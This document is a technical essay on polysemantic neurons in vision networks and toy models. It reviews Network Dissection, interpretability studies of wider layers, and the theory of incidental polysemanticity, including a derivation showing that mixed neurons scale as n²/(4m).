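Suppose a neuron highlights 1,000 pixels across the dataset, dogs cover 2,000 pixels, and 500 pixels are in both regions. The union contains 1,000 + 2,000 − 500 = 2,500 pixels, so the IoU is 500 / 2,500 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed 0.04, the neuron gets only the label with the highest IoU.

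Network Dissection summarizes a layer by its number of detectors, which are neurons with a label, and its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different labels. If 15 neurons in a layer of 100 detect dogs and 25 others each detect something different, the layer has 40 detectors but only 26 unique detectors. In a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also report the number of unique detectors divided by the number of neurons, which would be 0.26 here. They prefer the count of unique detectors for comparing networks because it better reflects how many concepts a layer covers.

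To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most excite a neuron and asked whether the label described them. They tested only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer (conv5) of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. The method is therefore most trustworthy for conv5, the main layer in the width experiment.

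### Rotating the neurons

Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether the neuron axes are special in a trained classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons were as interpretable as individual neurons. If that were generally true, a neuron's match with a concept would tell us little about that neuron, because almost any direction in the layer would match some concept.

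Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activation vectors of conv5, a 256-neuron layer in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, and scored the 256 rotated axes as though they were neurons. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction produced smaller losses.

The rotation removes no information, since a later layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ordinary training also works on the rotated output. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, rotated their output, and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. The loss of detectors therefore comes from the change of axes and has almost nothing to do with how useful the layer is.

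This is good evidence that training on photographs puts some features on or near the neuron axes, as expected in a layer with a privileged basis. It is weaker evidence that individual neurons respond to only one feature. A fifth of the unique detectors remained after the rotation, so even random directions sometimes reach an IoU of 0.04. The neuron axes may also be better than random directions without being the best. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an automated measure of interpretability to search for better directions in trained image classifiers. They found some that were more interpretable than the individual neurons, which is consistent with superposition.

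The number of detectors can also change a lot at a fixed width. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, top-1 accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. They suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the features away from the neuron axes. If they are right, neurons in a network trained on real images can be mixed even without a shortage of neurons.

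### Tripling the width of AlexNet

Researchers had paid less attention to width than to depth, partly because extra neurons in a convolutional layer add a lot of computation for a small gain in accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet and increased conv5 from 256 to 768 neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in the image (global average pooling) and connected the 768 averages directly to the output classes. After training on Places365, a dataset of 365 types of scene, the widened network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more detectors in conv5, and many more unique detectors.

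Zhou and colleagues added a second version, in which they also tripled the number of neurons in every earlier convolutional layer except the first. It was about half a point more accurate than the standard network and had more unique detectors throughout the convolutional layers. The increase in detectors is unlikely to be due to chance differences in starting weights, because three standard-width AlexNets trained from different random starts had similar numbers of detectors.

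Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts. If that number stays constant while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 neurons, the ratio of unique detectors to neurons falls to three eighths (768/2,048) of its earlier value. The widest layer would then have the lowest ratio of the three, although it covers as many concepts as the others.

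Bau and colleagues suggest two explanations for the plateau. AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate the factors that explain an image, or scene recognition may benefit from only a limited number of separate concepts. Their other experiments give the second explanation some indirect support, because the training task influenced which detectors appeared. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, and a network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors.

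If the number of unique detectors levels off because the task needs only so many concepts, the layer has run out of features to add and the remaining neurons are spare. They might duplicate existing detectors or do very little. If it levels off because the network has failed to separate the concepts, the remaining neurons may well be mixed. Random starting weights could also cause a plateau by assigning several features to the same neuron. The number of unique detectors isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, because a neuron without a label might be mixed, inactive or dedicated to something that is not in Broden.

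### What the experiment says about mixing

Network Dissection measures whether a neuron matches a concept, but a neuron can match one concept while responding to several others. Suppose the earlier neuron's 1,000 highlighted pixels were divided evenly among eight unrelated concepts, each covering 2,000 pixels. Each concept would overlap with 125 highlighted pixels, giving an IoU of 125/2,875 = 0.043, which is high enough for the neuron to count as a detector. Zhou and colleagues show a neuron in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, which they describe as a generalization of a concept.

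The method also examines only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. Zhou and colleagues found one neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses, but both respond to the colour brown when weaker activations are included. They chose a strict threshold because it reveals the more specific concept, which is sensible for labelling neurons but hides weaker responses like those of the partly mixed neurons in the toy networks.

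The extra unique detectors show that more concepts have a neuron that responds to them, but they don't show that fewer neurons are mixed. In the capacity calculation, a wider layer gives more features their own dimension but also adds new features that share dimensions, and either effect could raise the number of unique detectors.

The two networks also differ in more than width. The standard AlexNet has 256 neurons in conv5 and several fully connected layers after it, while the wide network has 768 neurons and no such layers. Each output of the wide network is a weighted sum of the neurons' average activations, so the class scores depend much more directly on individual neurons, which might by itself encourage clean neurons. A network with the new ending and 256 neurons would have separated the two changes. The steps from 768 to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons come closer to changing only the width,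 and the number of unique concepts hardly changed in those steps.

Zhou and colleagues list several biases of their own method:

- It misses concepts that are not in Broden, such as "the corner of a room".
- It can miss neurons that are more specific than the labels. A neuron for the legs of wooden stools would overlap poorly with "chair".
- It can't identify a group of neurons that represents a concept jointly.
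- The number of unique detectors may favour large networks.

The last bias favors wider layers, because a layer with more neurons has more chances to reach the cut-off for some concept, even if each neuron is no cleaner than before. Scoring a randomly rotated copy of the widened layer would help measure this effect.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues don't justify their IoU cut-off of 0.04, and that even the best matches they show reach about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of neurons pass the cut-off, and they cover only about a quarter of the concepts. A single concept can have many detectors, with up to 37 neurons matching "airplane". He also argues that a neuron represents a concept only if removing it impairs the network's handling of that concept.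 In a follow-up study by Bau's group, removing neurons had little effect on overall accuracy. It reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case.

Some of the low scores follow from the method. A neuron highlights only about 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers 5% of them can't have an IoU much above 0.1, even if every highlighted pixel lies inside it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off leaves the ranking of networks the same, so the comparison between widths probably doesn't depend on the exact value. If only a quarter of the concepts have a detector in ResNet, as Freiesleben reports, the plateau in the smaller AlexNet is unlikely to come from a shortage of concepts in Broden. Freiesleben's 37 airplane neurons show that additional neurons can duplicate a concept that the layer already covers.

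### Asking people to predict what a neuron responds to

A test with human participants doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used such a test to compare nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They expected larger models to do better partly because these would need less superposition.

Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. Guessing gives 50% correct. The researchers chose 84 neurons at random from each model, and 30 people judged each neuron. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

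People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, and this hardly depended on the model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs appeared slightly worse. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, including ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, a version with wider layers, which are the pair closest to a test of width alone.

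This result is only limited evidence against the width prediction. People were no better at predicting the behaviour of a randomly chosen neuron in a larger model, but 84 neurons per model may be too few to detect a small improvement. Mixed neurons can also score well on the test. If a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and both appear among the nine examples, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of a cat. A change from two meanings to one might therefore leave the score almost unchanged.

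The easy version of the task used the images with the most extreme activations in the whole dataset. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on many more images, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried images with slightly less extreme activations, starting from the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and neurons that were easy to interpret in the first version were not reliably so in the harder ones. A neuron's top images therefore give an incomplete account of what it does, which is also a weakness of Network Dissection. The harder versions might have been a more sensitive test of width, but they were not run on the wider ResNet.

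### Millions of neurons, and a hint in favour of width

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of image similarity. The software compares each of the two new images with the example images and estimates the probability of a correct choice. Its scores correlate with human scores at 0.80 for individual neurons, close to the maximum that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the software to pick the easiest and hardest neurons in two networks before any person had seen them, and results from new participants agreed with the predictions.

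They applied the software to more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. This complicates any comparison by size, because larger models are often more accurate.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that layers that were wider relative to the rest of their model tended to have higher interpretability scores. They sorted the layers into five groups by relative width and averaged the scores in each group. The correlation between width and score was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers (0.70 using only ranks) and 0.41 for batch normalization layers (0.50 using only ranks). They take this as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more of them, could make a model easier to interpret.

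This is weak evidence, though. A correlation between five averages is usually much higher than one between individual layers, because averaging removes most of the variation. The rank correlation of 0.70 also means that the score didn't rise at every step across the five groups. A more serious problem is that convolutional networks tend to have their widest layers near the end, and the same study found that later layers score higher for most layer types. The researchers name depth as a possible confounder. Because they used relative width, the result compares layers within a model and doesn't show what would happen if someone widened a given layer and retrained the network.

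The relationship between depth and mixing may depend on the measure. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores neurons directly for polysemanticity. The median neuron in a later stage of the network scores higher than three quarters of the neurons in the stage before it. This need not contradict the other result, because a neuron with two clear meanings could be easy to predict and still be polysemantic. But it shows why one can't infer the effect of width by comparing layers that also differ in depth.

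### When wider layers had less clear neurons

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) compared what neurons respond to in narrow and wide networks trained on the same task. The first task was classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, with either 20 or 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Both versions classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly.

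They examined single neurons in this layer with feature visualization, using each neuron's axis as the target direction. To visualize directions that involve many neurons, they used an activation atlas, which arranges the activation vectors for all the training images on a two-dimensional map so that similar vectors lie close together. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell, and adjusts an image until the layer's activation points in the direction of that average.

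In the narrow network, the images for single neurons were about as interpretable as those in the atlas. In the wide network, the atlas was clearer, but the single neurons were not interpretable. Unlike the narrow atlas, the wide one separated different ways of writing the same digit, such as a 4 with a closed top, a 2 with a loop and a 7 with a bar through it.

Two other datasets gave similar results. Gilboa and Gur-Ari shifted MNIST digits sideways by varying amounts, and the wide network's activations for a digit formed a ring, with position on the ring corresponding to the size of the shift. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they also widened the convolutional layers and compared widths of 64 and 2,048. The wide network separated cars by colour and horses by whether they faced left or right. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for the narrow network, and its individual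 neurons were again harder to interpret.

In the wide network, information appeared to be spread across all 2,048 neurons, and the activation vectors were not sparse. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not find a few neurons that behaved like the 20 neurons of the narrow network while the rest went unused.

The additional detail in the wide layers was useful for other tasks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to recognize how far a digit had been shifted, then froze them and trained a new final layer to recognize the digit itself. They gave the narrower networks more layers so that all had about the same number of parameters, from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 hidden layers of 250. Accuracy on the original task hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the new task rose a lot as width increased. Part of the gain came from removing a bottleneck, since accuracy rose fastest up to a width of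 784, the number of pixels in the image, and more slowly after that.

The evidence about single neurons is weaker than the evidence about the whole layer. Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged visualizations of randomly selected neurons by eye. The comparison may also favour the atlas. Its target directions are averages of activations from real images, so an image that matches them is likely to look natural. A single neuron's axis is a direction in which all the other neurons are at zero. If activations in the wide layer are dense, no natural image comes close to that direction, and the method may produce a strange image even for a neuron with a clear preference. Showing the photographs that most activate each neuron would have been a useful check.

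### How directions can improve while neurons don't

The result makes sense because the clarity of a direction and the clarity of a neuron depend on different things. For example, a layer of m neurons could represent 10 features, about the number of digit classes, with one direction per feature. Each direction has length one and uses every neuron equally, with entries of 1/√m or −1/√m chosen at random. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so each feature has a capacity of about 1/(1 + 9/m) under the definition given earlier.

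| | 20 neurons | 2,048 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap between two features | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Capacity of each feature | about 0.69 | about 0.996 |
| Features that affect each neuron | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of one feature on one neuron | ±0.22 | ±0.02 |

The wider layer has almost no interference, and a later layer could read each feature nearly perfectly. Yet every neuron still mixes all ten features, and each feature's effect on a single neuron is ten times smaller. A ReLU would set the negative effects to zero when a feature appears alone, but each neuron would still respond to about half of the features.

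This illustrates what is possible, but trained networks don't have random feature directions. It still suggests why training might leave a wide layer mixed. Random directions already overlap so little that rearranging them would reduce the loss only slightly. Clean neurons would need some other pressure, such as a penalty that favours having few active neurons.

By contrast, widening a sparse autoencoder can produce more clean neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an extra layer that researchers attach to an already trained network to rewrite its activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that as this layer gets wider, the number of neurons above any given threshold of monosemanticity increases, and the neurons cover a wider range of scores. In most cases they score better than the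 neurons of CLIP, the underlying image model. However, CLIP itself is not widened, and the extra layer's training explicitly rewards sparse activations. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoders in an exploratory test with their own score, so the benefit may depend on the measure.

### Networks so wide that their weights barely move

Theorists often let a neural network's width go to infinity. With a suitable scaling of the weights, training then changes the activations negligibly relative to their starting values, although the network's output changes a great deal. This is called lazy training.

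This happens because many small changes can add up. Suppose the last hidden layer has m neurons with activations of around 1, and the weights from these neurons to an output start at around 1/√m in size, as in the networks of Gilboa and Gur-Ari. If every activation changes by a small amount δ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about m · δ · (1/√m) = δ√m. To raise the output by 1, each activation only has to change by about 1/√m. This required change shrinks as the layer widens, from 0.22 with 20 neurons to 0.02 with 2,048.

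Gilboa and Gur-Ari expected that an activation atlas of a network in this regime would not be interpretable, because the activations would be almost the same as before training. Their atlas of an untrained network showed no clear clusters or recognizable images. However, they pointed out that the final classifier uses only a few directions in activation space, 10 if there are 10 classes, and that the activations can change substantially along those directions even if they hardly change overall. Interpretable features might therefore exist in this small subspace, a question they left to future work.

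They did not discuss what lazy training would mean for polysemantic neurons, but the implication seems fairly direct. A neuron whose weights barely change will respond after training to roughly what it responded to at its random initialization, and there is no reason for a random combination of inputs to correspond to one feature. In this limit, widening a layer would keep its neurons mixed, however few features the task involves.

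It is unclear how close practical networks come to this limit. The wide MNIST network of Gilboa and Gur-Ari probably wasn't very close, since its atlas had detailed structure and the untrained network's did not. AlexNet wasn't either, at least at its standard width. Zhou and colleagues followed its conv5 neurons during training. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps, and some neurons changed what they detected, including one that switched from roads to cars.

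## How can neurons stay mixed when there are more neurons than features?

Nobody knows how many features a trained image classifier represents, so a mixed neuron in a wide layer may only mean that the layer still has fewer neurons than features. In *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training a toy network with at least as many neurons as features. Some neurons still ended up with two features because of the random starting weights. If one neuron happens to respond slightly more than any other to both dogs and airplanes before training, training can strengthen both responses until that neuron represents both features. In a 2024 workshop version, Lecomte and colleagues described noise in the network as a second cause.

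### A toy autoencoder with room to spare

The network is a variant of the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. It still reads features back with the weights that wrote them into the hidden layer, and it still has a ReLU at the output, but Lecomte and colleagues made four changes:

- The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are features (m ≥ n).
- Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1.
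- The network has no biases.
- The training loss includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, with strength λ.

Write Wᵢ for the direction of feature i, a list of m numbers, and Wᵢₖ for its entry on neuron k. When feature i is the only one present, the hidden activations are simply Wᵢ. The loss is therefore the single-feature loss of the original autoencoder, with all features equally important, plus the penalty:

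L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first two terms are zero if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product. Here are two ways to store four features in four neurons:

| | One feature per neuron | Two features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
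| W₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| W₃ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| W₄ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 4λ | 4λ |

The two arrangements have the same loss. The penalty makes the best value of each weight very slightly less than 1, by the same amount in both. Any mixture of the two also has the same loss, with each neuron representing zero, one or two features. A neuron can't represent three, because two of them would have weights of the same sign and so a positive dot product.

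A shared neuron here represents an antipodal pair of features, going to +1 for a dog and −1 for an airplane. It can take both signs because the hidden layer has no ReLU, and the output ReLU keeps the two features apart. A linear output layer couldn't separate them. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are.

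When there are more neurons than features, features don't need to share neurons. Sharing causes no errors, though, because the training data never contain two features together. The loss therefore doesn't favour single-feature neurons over mixed ones, and whether neurons end up mixed depends on the initial weights. A commenter on the forum where the work first appeared predicted much less mixing if features did appear together.

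### Why the model needs the L1 penalty

If λ were zero, the loss would depend only on the dot products between directions, which don't change when all the directions rotate together. The starting weights don't favour any axis either, because Lecomte and colleagues drew each one from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and a standard deviation on the order of 1/√m, which makes every orientation of the vectors equally likely. Training would therefore not tend to line features up with neurons.

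The same commenter asked why the penalty was necessary. Two features that never appear together can share a neuron without increasing the loss, whether or not there is a penalty, so the commenter expected that removing it would produce "a complicated mess where every neuron is highly polysemantic". Lecomte and colleagues agreed that every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature. But they replied that it makes little sense to ask what an individual neuron represents in a rotationally symmetric network, and that one should look at the angles between feature directions instead. With m ≥ n, the best solutions have angles of at least 90° between all directions, and it isn't clear that this should be called polysemantic. The commenter accepted the point.

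The penalty creates a privileged basis, because a feature adds least to the loss when it sits on a single neuron. Another commenter asked whether the features might be only partly aligned with the neurons, which would make the mixing an ordinary result of rotation. Lecomte and colleagues answered that every weight in their experiments ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1. The number of features on a neuron is therefore unambiguous in this model, unlike in most real networks.

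### The three forces on a feature's direction

Training moves each direction downhill on the loss. Treating training time t as continuous, which is roughly the number of steps, the direction of feature i changes at the rate

dWᵢ/dt = 4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − 4 Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ·sign(Wᵢ)

The two factors of 4 can go, because dropping them only rescales λ and the unit of time. Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces:

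- Feature benefit, (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ, lengthens the direction until its length is 1. It multiplies every entry by the same factor, so a large entry gains more than a small one.
- Interference, −Σ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ, pushes Wᵢ away from every other direction that forms an angle of less than 90° with it. Directions at 90° or more have no effect.
- Regularization, −λ·sign(Wᵢ), moves every nonzero entry toward zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

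### How one weight wins

Leave interference aside for now. The size of a nonzero entry then changes at the rate

d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(|Wᵢₖ| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

The growth term is proportional to the entry's size and the penalty term is constant, so entries larger than θ grow and entries smaller than θ shrink to zero. The difference between any two nonzero entries also grows in proportion to its size, with the same constant for every pair. Entries therefore never overtake one another, and the one that starts largest stays largest.

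The threshold doesn't stay where it is. The length of Wᵢ changes slowly compared with its individual entries, so growth and penalty nearly balance:

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁

Substituting this into the definition of θ gives θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁, an average of the entries' sizes in which larger entries count for more. Unless all remaining entries are equal in size, some lie below this average and shrink toward zero. Once they are gone, the average of the rest is higher, and the smallest remaining entries fall below it.

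For example, a direction might have three entries left, of sizes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.35. Its threshold is 0.97/1.65 ≈ 0.59, so the 0.35 entry shrinks, while the other two are above the threshold, though the 0.6 entry only just. The gaps between the three entries all stretch by the same factor, and when the smallest entry reaches zero, the other two are about 0.81 and 0.58. The threshold has risen to about 0.72, so the 0.58 entry now shrinks too. Only the entry that started at 0.7 remains, at about 1.

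The speed of this process follows from adding up the rates of all m′ remaining entries. Write s for the L1 norm. With ‖Wᵢ‖ close to 1, the balance above says that 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λs, so

ds/dt ≈ λs·s − λm′ = −λ(m′ − s²)

If all remaining entries were equal, s² would equal m′ and nothing would change. With unequal entries, s² is smaller than m′. As long as s² stays at a roughly constant fraction of m′, s falls at a rate proportional to λs², which means it falls as 1/(λt). Under reasonable assumptions about the starting weights, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the L1 norm stays on the order of √m until t ≈ 1/(λ√m), then falls as 1/(λt), and levels off at a constant at t ≈ 1/λ. The number of remaining entries is roughly the square of the norm, since m′ entries of equal size would have an L1 norm of √m′.

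They also ran a numerical simulation of this process with m = 100,000 and λ = 0.00001. For those values, ignoring constant factors, the formulas give:

| Training time t | L1 norm of a direction | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 316 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

Nine tenths of the entries disappear in the first hundredth of the training time, and the last hundred take most of the remaining time. A weaker penalty slows this process but doesn't change its end point. However, if λ is much larger than the entries' starting size of about 1/√m, the threshold starts above all of them and the penalty removes every entry at once.

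Lecomte and colleagues are confident about this part of the theory. It treats each feature separately and assigns it to exactly one neuron, normally the one on which its starting weight was largest. Nothing in it prevents two features from being assigned to the same neuron.

### When two features meet on a neuron

Lecomte and colleagues argue informally that feature benefit dominates interference, which connects the features, as long as m ≥ n. At the start of training, the dot product of two random directions is on the order of 1/√m, and half of the dot products are negative and have no effect. The combined push of all other features against the length of Wᵢ is then on the order of n/m, while feature benefit is on the order of 1.

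That is a slight overstatement when m = n, because n/m is then also of order 1. The starting directions in the simulation above had a length of about 0.9, so feature benefit lengthens Wᵢ with a strength of (1 − 0.81) × 0.81 ≈ 0.15, and interference opposes it with a strength of about 0.33·n/m. Interference is therefore stronger at m = n, but drops to about half the strength of feature benefit at m = 4n. It also fades quickly, because two directions with a positive dot product push each other away, and their dot product shrinks exponentially within a few units of time. Most of the initial overlap should be gone by the time the L1 norm begins to fall, at t ≈ 1/(λ√m), which is 316 in the example.

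Interference returns later, when each direction has few nonzero entries left and two directions share a single neuron k. Their dot product is then just Wᵢₖ·Wⱼₖ, and its sign determines what happens. Lecomte and colleagues call the two cases benign and malign collisions.

If the entries have opposite signs, their product is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. The collision is benign because neither feature affects the other. Both entries can keep growing, and if each outgrows the other entries for its feature, the neuron ends up representing both features.

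If the entries have the same sign, the collision is malign. Interference shrinks Wᵢₖ at the rate Wᵢₖ·Wⱼₖ² and Wⱼₖ at the rate Wⱼₖ·Wᵢₖ², so the squares of the two entries fall by equal amounts and the smaller entry reaches zero first. If the entries start at 0.5 and 0.4, their squares are 0.25 and 0.16. When the smaller entry reaches zero, the square of the larger is 0.09, which leaves an entry of 0.3 that can grow again. If they start at 0.5 and 0.49, the larger entry is left at only about 0.1, and the penalty may well remove it too. *Incidental polysemanticity* likewise describes one or both of the weights quickly dropping to zero. A feature whose entry reaches zero has to settle on another neuron, usually the one with its next-largest entry.

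Training therefore separates two features that collide with the same sign and leaves them together if they collide with opposite signs.

### How many neurons end up mixed

Before training, every neuron is equally likely to have the largest weight for a given feature. Two features therefore have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half of the time, so the probability of a benign collision is 1/(2m). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The expected number of mixed neurons is

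n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

The arithmetic is the same as in the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday even though there are 365 possible days, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula by training the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, and they describe the constant of ¼ as fairly accurate. For n = 256 the formula gives:

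| Neurons m | Neurons per feature | Mixed neurons | Share of features on a mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 | 0.8% |

The last row lies outside the range of the experiment. Even there, the expected number is 1, so if collisions are roughly independent, a training run would end with no mixed neurons only about 37% of the time. The experiment varied only m, so it directly confirms the 1/m scaling but not the n² scaling, which depends on the argument about pairs.

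Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is incomplete because they have not proved that the largest starting weight stays the largest once all three forces act together. Early interference or a malign collision could change the winner, so they regard the largest starting weight only as the most likely one. They suggest studying the limit of a very weak penalty, where interference would end long before the weights thin out, and one could then assume that no two directions ever have a positive dot product.

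The formula may not need the largest weight to win, however. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. Suppose that every feature ends up in a random free place, including those that lost a malign collision and had to move. Then n features occupy n of the 2m places at random, and the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

m × n/(2m) × (n − 1)/(2m − 1) = n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1))

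For n = m = 256 this is 63.9, close to the 63.75 from counting pairs. So the estimate holds if the winners are spread at random, regardless of which weights win. This may also explain why the formula works well even at m = n. Counting pairs treats three features on one neuron as three separate collisions and ignores where the losers go, and both happen often there.

At m = n = 256, the network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but about 64 neurons have two features, 128 have one and 64 have none.

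### What this means for width

In the capacity calculation, sharing ended as soon as there were as many neurons as features. Here half of the features still share a neuron at that width. The share of features on a mixed neuron is twice the number of mixed neurons divided by n, or n/(2m). It depends only on the number of neurons per feature:

- With one neuron per feature, half of the features share.
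- With ten neurons per feature, 5% share.
- With a hundred neurons per feature, 0.5% share.

Making the network larger while keeping that ratio constant doesn't reduce the share. To bring the expected number of mixed neurons down to one, m has to reach n²/4, which is 25 million neurons for 10,000 features and 250 billion for a million features. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that adding neurons is a resource-intensive but feasible remedy when mixing comes from superposition in a layer without a privileged basis, where the number of neurons only has to match the number of features. They consider it much less realistic as a remedy for incidental mixing.

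How much this matters depends on the goal. Someone who needs every neuron to be clean, for instance to be sure that no neuron has a second meaning, needs the n² width. If it is enough for most features to have a clean neuron, ten neurons per feature will give one to 95% of them, whatever the size of n. With a million features and ten million neurons, about 25,000 neurons would be mixed, or a quarter of a percent of the layer.

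The n² also appears in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), in a proof about sparse autoencoders that assumes at least n² neurons for n features. With that many neurons, each feature can very likely be assigned its own neuron whose random starting weights already align strongly with it. From that starting point, the proof shows that training aligns the neuron almost perfectly with its feature. The n² condition is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary, so this result is weaker than the collision count, which predicts how much mixing remains at smaller widths. In both cases, though, the width has to be large enough for random initialization to give every feature a good neuron.

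Since the mixing depends on the starting point and the course of training, changing those might reduce it with fewer resources than adding width. Lecomte and colleagues propose duplicating a mixed neuron in a trained network and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same signal. They would then add a little noise to the incoming weights and train for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the two features. They report no test of this idea.

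In their own toy model, the equations suggest that the operation would work about half the time. Because each weight there is used for both writing and reading, one would divide the weights of both copies by √2 instead of halving the outgoing ones. After the duplication, each feature has two equal entries, and noise determines which one wins. The two features have opposite signs on both copies, so they don't interfere, and nothing pushes them toward different copies. They end up on the same copy with probability ½. Repeating the operation on the neurons that are still mixed would halve their number each time. When m = n, there are as many unused neurons as mixed ones, so the copies could replace unused neurons. A network of 256 neurons could in principle reach one feature per neuron this way, while widening before training would require about 16,000 neurons to come close.

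Lecomte and colleagues also ask whether one can distinguish incidental mixing from mixing forced by a shortage of neurons by looking only at the trained network. In the toy model one can, because unused neurons next to mixed ones show that the layer had neurons to spare. There is no such easy sign in real networks as long as nobody can list their features, and it is still unknown how much of their mixing is incidental.

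### A wide network that stayed mixed for other reasons

In a more ordinary network, a width above n² isn't always enough to prevent mixing. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own two input coordinates, one that identifies the cluster and one that determines the answer. A clean neuron would respond to only the two coordinates of one cluster. If all 50 coordinates count as features, n² is 2,500, and the collision formula predicts 2,500/16,384 ≈ 0.15 mixed neurons.

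Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialized if the cosine between its weights and the plane of some cluster's two coordinates was at least 0.9. In the ReLU network, about 3,900 neurons were active, and only 16% were specialized. About two thirds of the specialized neurons had more than half of their activation energy (the average squared activation) on inputs from their own cluster. When they randomized the weight directions as a check, almost no neurons reached 0.9, so training produced the specialization.

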